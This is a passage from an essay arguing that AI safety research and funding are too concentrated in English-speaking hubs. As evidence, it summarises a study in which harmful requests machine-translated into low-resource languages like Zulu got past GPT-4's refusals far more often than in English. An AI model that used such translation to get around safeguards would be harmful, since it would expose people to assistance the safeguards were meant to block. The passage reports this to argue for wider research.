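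Researchers in a few English-speaking cities can overlook problems that appear elsewhere. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, including Zulu, Scots Gaelic and Guarani, which millions of people in Paraguay speak. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, complied with about 1 percent of the requests in English and 53 percent in Zulu. When an attacker could try several of these languages, it complied with 79 percent.

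GPT-4 is out of date, and newer models probably handle rare languages better. The experiment still shows that a developer in San Francisco, despite the advantages of being in a hub, had missed a weakness that anyone could find with a free translation website. But the people who found it were in Rhode Island, so they didn't need to live near Paraguay to discover it. A later review by Yong and colleagues, covering nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024, found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention.

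A team in Asunción could judge things that a translation website can't, such as whether an answer in Guarani would really help a criminal, or whether a model gives good advice to someone who mixes Guarani and Spanish in the same sentence, as many Paraguayans do. Local knowledge matters even more in law. A researcher who wants to know whether a Brazilian court would hold a developer liable for an AI agent's actions needs a Brazilian lawyer. Astralis already funds this kind of work in Europe by supporting the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI.

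Some of the narrowness comes from donors' priorities rather than their location. Coefficient's call for new safety organisations excludes proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A team that wanted to study how criminals use cloned voices to defraud pensioners would therefore be ineligible, whether it was in Lima or Berkeley.
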